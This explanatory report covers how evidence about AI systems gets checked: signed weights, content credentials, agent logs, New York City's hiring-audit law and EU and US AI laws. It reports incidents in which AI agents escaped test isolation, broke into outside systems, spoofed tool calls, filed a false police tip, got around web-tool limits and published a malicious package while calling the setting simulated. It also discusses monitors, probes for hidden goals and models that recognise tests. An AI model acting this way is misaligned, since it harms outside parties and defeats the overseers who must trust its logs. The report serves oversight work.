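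### Signed weights and training histories

A hospital that runs a model on its own machines needs to know whether the files it downloaded are the ones the developer released. The Model Signing project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) provides a tool for this, which hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes and signs the list. If anyone later changes even one weight, one of the numbers that training produces, verification fails. As with software packages, the verifier has to tell the tool whose signature to expect.

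A signature of this type covers the finished files, not how they were made. If someone slipped poisoned examples into the training data, the developer will sign the resulting model in good faith and the signature will verify.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) proposes a framework, developed at Intel Labs, for recording a model's history. It tracks the training data, algorithm, software, settings and weights, along with details such as the licence. Every step that changes one of these has to produce an authenticated record, and protected hardware attests to the system that carried out the step. A verifier can then compare the records with what should have happened.

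For example, a company might hire a contractor to fine-tune a model and then distribute it through a public hub. The contractor could skip part of the training to save money, and the hub could attach the signature of a different model. Atlas aims to make both detectable, because a step would be missing from the records or a hash wouldn't match. The verifier doesn't need access to the training data, which the company may want to keep secret. But a matching hash shows only that the data hasn't changed, so a verifier who hasn't seen the data can't judge its quality.

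Atlas treats contractors, hubs and developers as possible attackers, but assumes that verifiers are honest, evaluate the records properly and publish what they find. This is normal for a security design, but it means the paper takes the checking for granted. The prototype ran on two fine-tuning jobs, for the language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. These runs can show that a system can produce the records, but not that anybody would read them.

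The same hardware could help readers detect inflated benchmark scores, which they can't do from a signature on a model card. Spoczynski and colleagues cite a system called Laminator, which uses protected hardware to generate model cards whose stated properties others can verify. A reader could then confirm, without rerunning the test, that a score came from a particular test of a particular model, but would still have to judge whether the test was sensible.

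Programmers usually load a model with one line of code. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, that line names the model, and the library fetches and loads the files. In 2025 at least, the standard loading function did not look for an OpenSSF signature, so programmers had to run a separate command to check for one, much as npm's users do. Often there would have been no signature to check, given how rarely developers signed their changes on Hugging Face.

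### Labels on AI-made images and video

The best-known standard for labelling media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and its labels are called *content credentials*. When an AI tool makes an image, it can add a signed record of which tool made the image and when, and a hash ties the record to the image. An editing program can add its own record for each later change. Photographers and news organisations were early users because they wanted to show that their pictures were real.

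The relying party here is someone scrolling through a feed, who will almost never examine a file's signatures, so the platform has to do it. The platform could verify the credentials on each upload and show a label, but many platforms strip this data when they compress the file. After that, even a careful viewer cannot verify the credentials.

In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with its content credentials attached, to eight large social platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any indication of the video's origin, and it put the notice in the description, not on the video. The same month, the news site Indicator reported that several platforms had together labelled only about 30% of 516 posts of AI-made images and videos.

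The Post's test was specifically about credentials, but it used only one video. Indicator's figure is based on many more posts, but it counts labels from any source, including a platform's own detection software, so it doesn't show how often platforms read credentials. Both tests are more than a year old, and platforms can quickly change how they handle uploads.

A platform that displayed every credential would still miss many AI-made images, because anyone can take a screenshot of one, and the copy will have no credentials. Most genuine photographs have none either, so viewers can't infer much from a missing label.

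### What an agent's log has to contain

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools. It might browse websites, fill in forms or change a company's code. When an agent does something harmful, investigators need to reconstruct what happened, but they can't question the agent afterwards as they could a human employee.

*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) sets out a format for such records, mainly for agents that write software. The format consists of a log of each session and a signed statement that links the sessions to the outcome, such as a code change.

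| Question for an investigator | Field in the record | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Which run was this? | Session identifier | Yes |
| What software was driving the model? | Name and version | Yes |
| Which model was it? | Model requested and model actually used | No |
| What happened, and when? | Timed events, such as prompts, tool calls and replies | At least one event |
| What did the run produce? | The outcome and its hash, in the signed statement | Yes |
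| Who is accountable? | Owner | Yes |
| Did a person review it? | Reviewers | No |

A record could satisfy the format without naming the model or showing that anybody reviewed its work. These fields are optional for practical reasons. For example, the software around an agent may not be able to identify exactly which version of a model responded. But an organisation that wanted to investigate incidents would have to make more of the fields compulsory.

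Most existing logs lack a link to the outcome. AI coding tools already keep transcripts, but Kainan and Hershman call a transcript with no record of what it affected "only a pile of logs". If a faulty change brings down a payment system, engineers need to trace the change back to the session that produced it. Under the proposal, the signed statement gives them the hash and location of each relevant log. A checkpoint before release can also refuse any change that has no valid statement.

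Both inventors work at JFrog, which sells tools for storing and releasing software. Their paper doesn't report the system in operation. They acknowledge that the signature doesn't show that the statement is complete or true, and that it can't stop someone from deleting the statement.

The accuracy of logs is a practical concern because an agent may tamper with its surroundings. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were supposed to stay isolated during internal tests got onto the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face. According to Kainan and Hershman, an independent review of the incident found spoofed tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. They recommend keeping logs out of the agent's reach.

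Outsiders also can't see how an agent came to make a request. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) gives the example of an agent that renews a company's cloud service. The cloud provider can see that the request is properly authenticated, but not what the employee asked for, what limits the agent had, or whether a malicious web page changed the agent's task. The company can offer its log, but in a dispute the provider would be relying on its opponent's records.

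Li and Xia suggest that each party sign for what it could know. The company would attest to the authority it gave the agent, and the provider would record what the agent did to its systems. If their accounts conflicted, the record would keep both. The paper presents a conceptual design with no experiments, and both sides would need to adopt compatible records before any dispute arose.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

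On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website that collects information about unsolved killings. The form suggested the sender might know something about one of the cases. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

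The police didn't know about the submission until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's tip records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

The website that received the false tip had a record of it the whole time. Anthropic must have kept a record too, since it could identify the date, the model and the task. Apparently nothing in the website's record led anyone to connect the tip with an AI company, and somebody had to look at Anthropic's record to make that connection. Because both records already existed, a legal duty to keep logs would have made no difference here.

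The spam marking was the only check that stopped a false lead before it reached detectives, although it would presumably also have stopped a badly worded tip from a real witness.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this type of case and three others. In the other three, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

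Anthropic found these cases during a review of its models' activity that began in July, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). Сизов takes this as a sign that Anthropic knew too little about what its models were doing at the time, which seems fair for the Philadelphia case. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can control its agents.

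### Searching 481 million transcripts

The same review had already found more serious incidents, and Anthropic's account of them explains in unusual detail how a company can overlook its own logs. In four cases, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

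Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access during a cybersecurity test. It found three incidents and disclosed them on 30 July. The search had missed another set of transcripts with internet access, which staff discovered in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Staff found a fourth incident in this set. It dated from January, so nobody had noticed it in the log for at least six months.

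The first search missed it because Anthropic was wrong about which tests could reach the internet. Any search limited to places where a problem seems possible can miss problems this way, because nobody knows about the misconfiguration that lets an agent reach the internet.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

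People couldn't have done this by reading. At one minute per transcript, one person would need about 915 years without stopping to read all 481 million. Even the flagged ones would take 77 working years of 2,000 hours each. One minute is hardly enough, since the runs in the four incidents each lasted 10 to 34 hours.

Automated review leaves fewer transcripts for people to check, but perhaps still too many. If the reviewing model had a hypothetical false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 harmless transcripts, the 9.2 million flagged transcripts would produce about 9,200 false alarms alongside the four real incidents. If staff responded by making the alarm less sensitive, they might miss one of the four.

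### Reading a genuine log wrongly

In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's database.

Anthropic's staff had read the transcript before the July disclosure. In it, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic accepted this at first and concluded that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. By September it had changed its mind and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

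The new view came from an experiment in which researchers restarted the model from points in the transcript, with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but mostly carried on attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The log accurately recorded what the model wrote, but this was a poor guide to why the model acted.

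Anthropic ran new monitors over the old transcripts. Those that read the model's reasoning after the fact would have caught every incident except the PyPI one, where the reasoning led the monitor to wrongly treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic already knew about these incidents when it tested them, so the result is weaker evidence than success on new incidents would be.

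The timing of a check matters as much as its accuracy. Reading a transcript in August can't undo a break-in from January, though it can prevent a repeat and let the company warn the victims. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that, if a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

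In all of these reviews, Anthropic was checking itself. METR's outside investigation is under way, and Anthropic has agreed to give it at least eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic has also published the full PyPI transcript, so anyone can dispute its reading of that transcript.

### Data that would give a verification rate

There don't seem to be any published figures on how often anyone verifies attested AI services, signed model weights or agent logs. Tests of content credentials come closest, but they cover testers' uploads, not the posts people see. Companies hold most of the missing figures.

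| Evidence | Occasion of reliance | What would count as a check | Who could count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | A customer sends data to an attested service | The customer's software compares the measurements and withholds the data if they are wrong | Customers, and makers of the software they connect with |
| Model signatures | Somebody loads a downloaded model | The loading tool verifies the signature and refuses a bad one | Makers of loading tools |
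| Content credentials | Somebody sees a post whose file had credentials at upload | The platform verifies them and shows the result | Platforms |
| Agent logs | An agent runs with access to outside systems | A person or monitor examines the log in time to act | Companies that run agents |

A cloud provider could easily count how often customers request attestation reports, but that count wouldn't show how often customers check the reports, just as the domain name resolvers that requested signatures then ignored them. Anthropic's 481 million transcripts can't serve as the denominator for a normal month either, because the search was a special effort after something had gone wrong.

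Tests with deliberately invalid artifacts would be more informative, and most would be cheap. A researcher could change one weight in a signed model and see which tools still load it, or offer a test service with altered firmware and count the clients that still send data. For agent logs, a company could plant transcripts of known bad behaviour among the real ones. If its reviewers caught all of 100 planted transcripts, chosen to resemble real incidents, the company could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 3% of such transcripts. It could also publish how many hours reviewers took to find each one.

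## AI audit and disclosure laws: who must produce evidence and who must check it

Much of the evidence about AI systems described so far is voluntary, but lawmakers have begun to require some of it. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software that screens job applicants, has been in force long enough for researchers and state auditors to study the results.

### What Local Law 144 requires

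New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) bars employers from screening candidates in the city with an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. Enforcement began in July 2023.

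The main figure in the summary is the *impact ratio*. Suppose a tool passes 60 of 200 men (30%) and 21 of 100 women (21%) to the next round. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an impact ratio of 0.7. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. For tools that give scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

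New York City's law on automated employment decision tools doesn't set a result that an audit must meet. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains in its guidance *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that employers don't have to take any specific action after a bad result, though they must still obey other laws against discrimination. The department doesn't approve auditors, and employers don't send it their audits. Job applicants are supposed to rely on the audit by reading its summary and deciding whether to apply.

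On its web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection invites the public to report employers that failed to get an audit, post a summary or give notice. The page doesn't mention audits with false results.

### Why a missing audit proves little

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for these audits (Wright et al., *Null Compliance*, 2024). They searched as a job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers about anything the students had missed. In total, they found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

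This doesn't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law, because an employer needs an audit only if its software meets the city's definition, and it decides for itself whether it does. Under the definition, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, the tool's output must be the only factor in a decision, count for more than any other factor, or overrule a conclusion reached another way. A company that gives the software's score 40% of the weight and no other factor more than 30% therefore needs an audit, while one that uses the same software but gives 50% to the score and 50% to an interview doesn't.

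Applicants can't see these weights. An employer with no audit online may not use such software, may have decided that the law doesn't cover it, may still be looking for an auditor, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but nobody knows how many of the 391 needed an audit, so the 5% isn't a compliance rate. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided them for New York City jobs to comply with the law.

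Some employers probably withheld bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But in interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market break that rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

An employer's lawyers might well advise against publishing an audit result, because a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone win a discrimination case worth much more than the penalty for not publishing. That penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day counts as a separate violation. The researchers put the maximum for a year at $547,500.

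### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all the audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register and employers post audits in many different places. Some employers had put the new year's audit at the same web address as the old one, so the old one was lost unless somebody had saved a copy. The researchers found 25 reports from 2023 but a 2024 successor for only 13 of them, although an employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year.

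Many of the audits could not have shown much about bias. If an employer doesn't have enough real data, an auditor may use "test data", for which the city has set no requirements. About 16% of the reports used test data, and some of those used scores from a random number generator. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so every impact ratio comes out close to 1, however biased the real tool is.

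Missing data was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change a group's selection rate. If a tool selects *s* of a group's *a* known applicants, and another *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true rate could be as low as *s*/(*a* + *x*) or as high as (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*).

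For example, suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 applicants known to be Black, and the most successful group also has a selection rate of 50%. The published impact ratio is 1. Now suppose 100 more applicants didn't state their race. If all of them were Black and rejected, the true rate would be 50 in 200 and the ratio 0.5. If all of them were Black and selected, the ratio would be 1.5. Under the first, extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the share would be 28%.

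In 53% of the audits, at least one published ratio was unfavourable (below 0.8). The gap between this figure and the nine in 386 is smaller than it looks, because each audit contains several ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53%.

A reader often couldn't tell how much of an audit was about the employer that posted it. The rules let employers pool data with others that use the same tool, and some employers' reports on one vendor's tools had many identical results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

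### How the city checked

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how New York City's enforcement department had applied the city's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

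The 17 possible violations are unproven, and some may concern the same company, so the figures don't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the possible violations involved the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. Their firm, DCI Consulting Group, has an interest in the subject because it produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied.

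The department had taken the names of the 32 companies from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so it was reviewing employers that had already posted an audit. The costly-verification models suggest starting with employers that had posted nothing, because an employer with a biased tool gains most by posting no audit and treating itself as outside the law. The department had no routine for finding such employers.

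The department mostly waited for complaints. To test how well that worked, the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline with complaints about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. In one case, the helpline told the caller to complain to the employer. The department's guidance also says that a complaint should include the name and type of the tool, which an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know.

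The department's commissioner at the time told the City Council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Given the test calls, this is weak evidence that employers were complying. Mayuga also said that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the city had given it no new resources to make up for its lack of expertise. The department could have asked the city's technology office for help reviewing audits, but the Comptroller found that it had largely not done so.

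*Null Compliance* describes the department as having no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller concluded that the law allowed such investigations but that the department rarely made them. The text of the law supports the Comptroller, at least in that its enforcement clause does not require a complaint first.

In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to provide clearer instructions for complaints, improve training, provide technical help with reviewing audits, and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also wouldn't commit to fully investigating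 the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decision-making was an early priority. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees. But as of 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144, and it is hard to find any published penalty since.

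### The EU, California and New York State

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, also covers hiring software, which it classes as "high-risk". The developer must document how it built and tested the system, and the system must log events automatically. The developer must keep the documentation for ten years and the logs for at least six months, and national authorities can ask to see both. Employers that use the system must keep any logs under their control.

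Before selling the system, the developer carries out a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For hiring software and most other uses on the list, the developer assesses its own system and signs a declaration. An outside organisation, called a notified body, has to take part only in some cases, including certain biometric systems and AI in products that already needed outside certification, such as many medical devices.

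None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the duties for listed uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. Developers must document these models and give the documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, restrict a model's sale and fine its developer.

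California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The largest of these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar, but it requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

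| Law and evidence required | Who receives it | Who must examine it | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144: summary of a yearly bias audit | The public, on the employer's website | Nobody | No specific penalty; up to $1,500 a day for using a tool without a proper audit |
| EU AI Act, hiring and most other listed uses, from December 2027: technical documentation, logs, declaration of conformity | National authorities, on request | The developer; authorities check a sample | Fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover for misleading an authority |
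| EU AI Act, systems that need outside certification, from December 2027 or August 2028: the same | A notified body, and authorities on request | The notified body | The same fines, and possible loss of the certificate |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk: documentation, test results, incident reports | The AI Office, mostly on request | Nobody routinely; the Commission may | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and possible limits on sale |
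| California SB 53: safety framework, report on each new model, risk summaries, incident reports | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | The Office, for incident reports only | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027: safety framework, incident reports | The public and a new state office | The new office is to assess developers | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

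For large companies, the EU fine is the higher of the two amounts. SB 53 exempts a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

### Claims that outsiders lack the access to check

An authority that examines a developer's evidence may still be unable to tell whether it is true. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (May 2026), Seth and Sankarapu argued that AI laws increasingly depend on claims that outsiders can't verify with the access they have. Their main example is the claim that a model has no hidden goals. Good answers in testing can't establish this, because the model may recognise that it is being tested.

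Seth and Sankarapu adapt a five-level scale of verifier access from Casper and colleagues. At the lowest level, a verifier can only send the model questions and read the replies. At the second, the verifier also sees documents about how the developer built and tested the model. The third level gives partial access to the model's internal workings, and the fourth gives full access. Seth and Sankarapu call the fifth "state-embedded", which presumably means that government verifiers work inside the company.

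They then compare the level of access that each law's evidence assumes with the level that outside verifiers routinely get. They base the second level on the voluntary agreements that four testing organisations, including METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, had with AI companies in 2024 and 2025. A law scores green if routine access is enough, amber if it falls short but a workable arrangement for controlled access could close the gap, and red if verifiers would need a kind of access that companies don't yet provide at scale.

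The paper scores 21 laws and other instruments and discusses seven in detail. It rates SB 53 red and the EU's rules for models with systemic risk amber. Singapore's testing scheme, AI Verify, scores best, with a mixture of green and amber, because many of its tests concern things that checkers can observe in a model's answers.

Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their scores depend heavily on judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 instruments against the legal texts. They list the same kinds of evidence, test results and documents, for SB 53 and the EU rules. SB 53 scores worse because they think verifying its claims about catastrophic risk would require looking inside the model.

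That seems a demanding reading of SB 53, which requires companies to describe how they assess risks, publish summaries of the results and avoid materially false statements. It doesn't require them to prove that a model has no hidden goals. An investigator could discover from a company's records, without access to the model, that it never ran a test it had reported. SB 53 also has civil penalties, though they are smaller than those in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. Seth and Sankarapu also write, incorrectly, that SB 53 dropped those penalties altogether.

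The EU's amber score may already be out of date because it reflects what companies gave testers voluntarily, before the Commission's new powers took effect. The Commission can now require access to a model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. If it uses this power, its testers could see much more than outside testers did in 2025.

Seth and Sankarapu propose that verifiers examine models' internal workings as well as their answers. One method is a linear probe, a simple program that learns to recognise a pattern in the numbers a model computes while writing an answer. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

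In their view, the strongest objection to this remedy is that internal evidence could be just as unreliable. A probe might pick up something that accompanies deception in the test but not in ordinary use, and a developer might train a model to satisfy the probe. They reply that a verifier should require agreement between the probe, an experiment that alters parts of the model to see which ones matter, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. They say that if a trial of this approach fails, lawmakers should ask developers for more modest claims.

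This reply is sensible, but regulators meanwhile have no reliable way to check for hidden goals. Experiments on the largest models remain especially hard because current secure hardware can't run them for an outside verifier without prohibitive overhead.

Another objection is that regulators of aircraft and medical devices already accept good tests and a reasoned case that the product is safe. Seth and Sankarapu agree that this works for many AI claims, including claims about bias. They argue that it doesn't work for claims about hidden goals, because engineers understand how aircraft fail much better than anybody understands how advanced AI models fail.

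Lack of access explains only part of what went wrong with Local Law 144. According to Wright and colleagues, employers and their auditors often couldn't access a vendor's software or training data. But anyone with a table of applicants can recalculate an impact ratio, and the city's department overlooked potential problems in reports that were already public.

### Duties to check and powers to check

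Local Law 144 creates a duty to produce evidence. The city may check that evidence but does not have to. Most of SB 53 works the same way. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports, but no official has to read the safety frameworks or the reports on new models. The state's attorney general may sue over a false statement, but someone must first notice that it is false. The RAISE Act goes further by creating an office to assess large developers and publish a report every year, though it is too early to know how closely the office will examine them.

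The EU's AI Act sets the clearest duties to check evidence. A notified body must examine a system's technical documentation and can ask for more evidence or further tests. An importer of a high-risk system must verify that the developer carried out the conformity assessment and wrote the documentation, and a distributor must verify that the system has the declaration and the required marking. Both could do this without noticing that a test result was false.

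EU product law, which the AI Act extends to AI systems, requires national authorities to check products "on an adequate scale". It sets no number, so one authority might test dozens of hiring tools a year while another might read the paperwork for two. The Act is even less specific about who should read the systems' logs. Developers have to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use, and employers have to monitor the systems they run, but both could meet these duties without anyone opening most of the logs.

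The Commission has broad powers to check general-purpose models but no duty to test any particular one. New York City's department could similarly choose whether to check, and it reviewed the audits of 32 companies over two years.

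## Arrangements that get AI evidence checked

Giving someone the power to check evidence does little unless something makes them use it. Other fields have found ways to make checking routine, and researchers and lawmakers are trying to adapt several of these methods to AI.

### Refusing whatever fails

The most dependable way to get evidence checked is probably to withhold something the issuer needs until the evidence passes. Certificate authorities obtain log timestamps because browsers reject certificates without them.

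A cloud company could do the same for AI by refusing to run a model whose files don't match its signed system card. A government procurement office could refuse to buy a model that hasn't been audited recently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends such purchasing rules, especially for health and defence. One precedent is the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components. According to *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), an executive order and purchasing rules made it a de facto requirement in the United States. This shows that buyers can make suppliers produce evidence, but not that anyone reads the lists.

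The main objection is that a gatekeeper will refuse good products, as pnpm's policy did with a security fix. Suppose a host examines 1,000 model releases, of which two are bad. If it catches both but wrongly refuses 2% of the others, about 20 of its 22 refusals are mistakes, and customers would soon demand exceptions.

Hosts can limit the damage by automatically refusing a model only for faults that a test can identify exactly, such as a broken signature or a missing audit. A person can decide the other cases by a deadline. Each exception should name one version of one model, so that the check still applies to everything else.

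### Attestations before an agent may act

A gatekeeper can also control single actions. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes that an AI agent should be free to plan as it likes but have no authority of its own to take certain high-risk actions. It would have to bring evidence to a piece of software called a hub:

1. The agent declares the action it wants to take. The hub replies with a random identifier for that request and a list of the evidence it needs.
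2. The agent collects the evidence from independent services, called oracles. Each oracle confirms one fact and signs it together with the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The hub verifies the signatures with keys it already holds. It rejects the request if anything is missing, out of date or tied to another identifier.
4. The hub applies a fixed rule to the confirmed facts. Unless the rule permits the action, the answer is no.
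5. If the rule permits it, the hub carries out the action or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. It records the decision and the evidence in a tamper-evident log.

In one example, an agent may release new code only if the code passed its tests, the tests cover at least 80% of it, two reviewers approved it, no review comments remain open and a scan found no serious vulnerabilities. In another, an agent may prescribe a controlled drug only after separate services confirm the patient's record, the drug interactions and the licence to prescribe. A monitor with access only to the agent's commands could not detect whether anyone had checked the interactions.

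Institutions already let doctors and financial officers reason as they please but require independent paperwork before certain acts. For AI, this arrangement so far exists only as a proof-of-concept program, with no measurements of how often it would stop a bad action or delay a good one.

Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges several risks. The hub can verify that an oracle signed a fact, but not that the fact is true, and a thief with an oracle's key could approve anything that oracle covers. Facts can change between the check and the action. An agent could also break a harmful plan into steps that each pass the check. Salfeld-Nebgen proposes keeping the expiry times short and adding human review of unusual patterns and ordinary limits on the agent's tools.

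Somebody also has to decide which actions are high-risk. Few organisations would have counted submitting a web form as high-risk, so the false tip to the Philadelphia police would probably have gone through.

### Sampling that nobody can predict

A verifier that can't check every record can choose some at random after the issuer has committed to them. Brazil's federal government used lotteries to decide which municipalities to audit. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8%. The effect is modest, and it came from audits that could lead to prosecution.

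The size of the sample depends on how rare the bad records are. Suppose a fraction *f* of a very large set of records is bad. A record drawn at random is good with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* records are all good with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A verifier who wants a probability *C* of drawing at least one bad record needs (1 − *f*)ⁿ to be no more than 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms gives the smallest sample that will do:

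*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *f*), rounded up.

With *C* = 95% and *f* = 1%, this is −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or 298.1, so the verifier needs 299 records.

| Share of records that are bad | Sample for a 95% chance | Sample for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad record, a checker needs a random sample of roughly three divided by the share of records that are bad. This number hardly depends on the size of the full set, so if 1% of records are bad, a sample of 299 is enough for a hundred thousand records or a hundred million.

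Random sampling is a poor way to find very rare, serious incidents. Anthropic's search found four in 481 million transcripts. A random sample would have needed about 254 million transcripts, more than half of the total, to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. For incidents this rare, it makes more sense to search for signs of trouble and use a random sample to show what the search is missing.

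The formula fails if records are missing. If a developer deletes every bad log before handing over the list, *f* is zero in what remains, and a verifier who reads all of it will find nothing. The verifier therefore needs an independent count of how many records should exist. Brundage and colleagues suggest protected channels for whistleblowers and *compute accounting*, tracking a company's use of computing power to see whether it has run anything it hasn't disclosed. If the developer can't produce a log that should exist, the verifier ought to count it as bad.

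### Planting bad records

The formula gives the chance of drawing a bad record, but reviewers may not notice it. If they overlook half of the bad records they see, the sample needed for a 1% fault rate grows from 299 to 598 records.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for target objects in a simulated baggage check. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who review AI logs are also looking for rare targets, because nearly all of the logs are harmless.

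An organisation can test its reviewers by slipping known bad records into their work. AI researchers have tried the same thing with whole models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an auditing game in which auditors had to discover a model's hidden objective. A team with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but a team that could only send the model questions did not. So the game tested the auditors' access as well as their skill.

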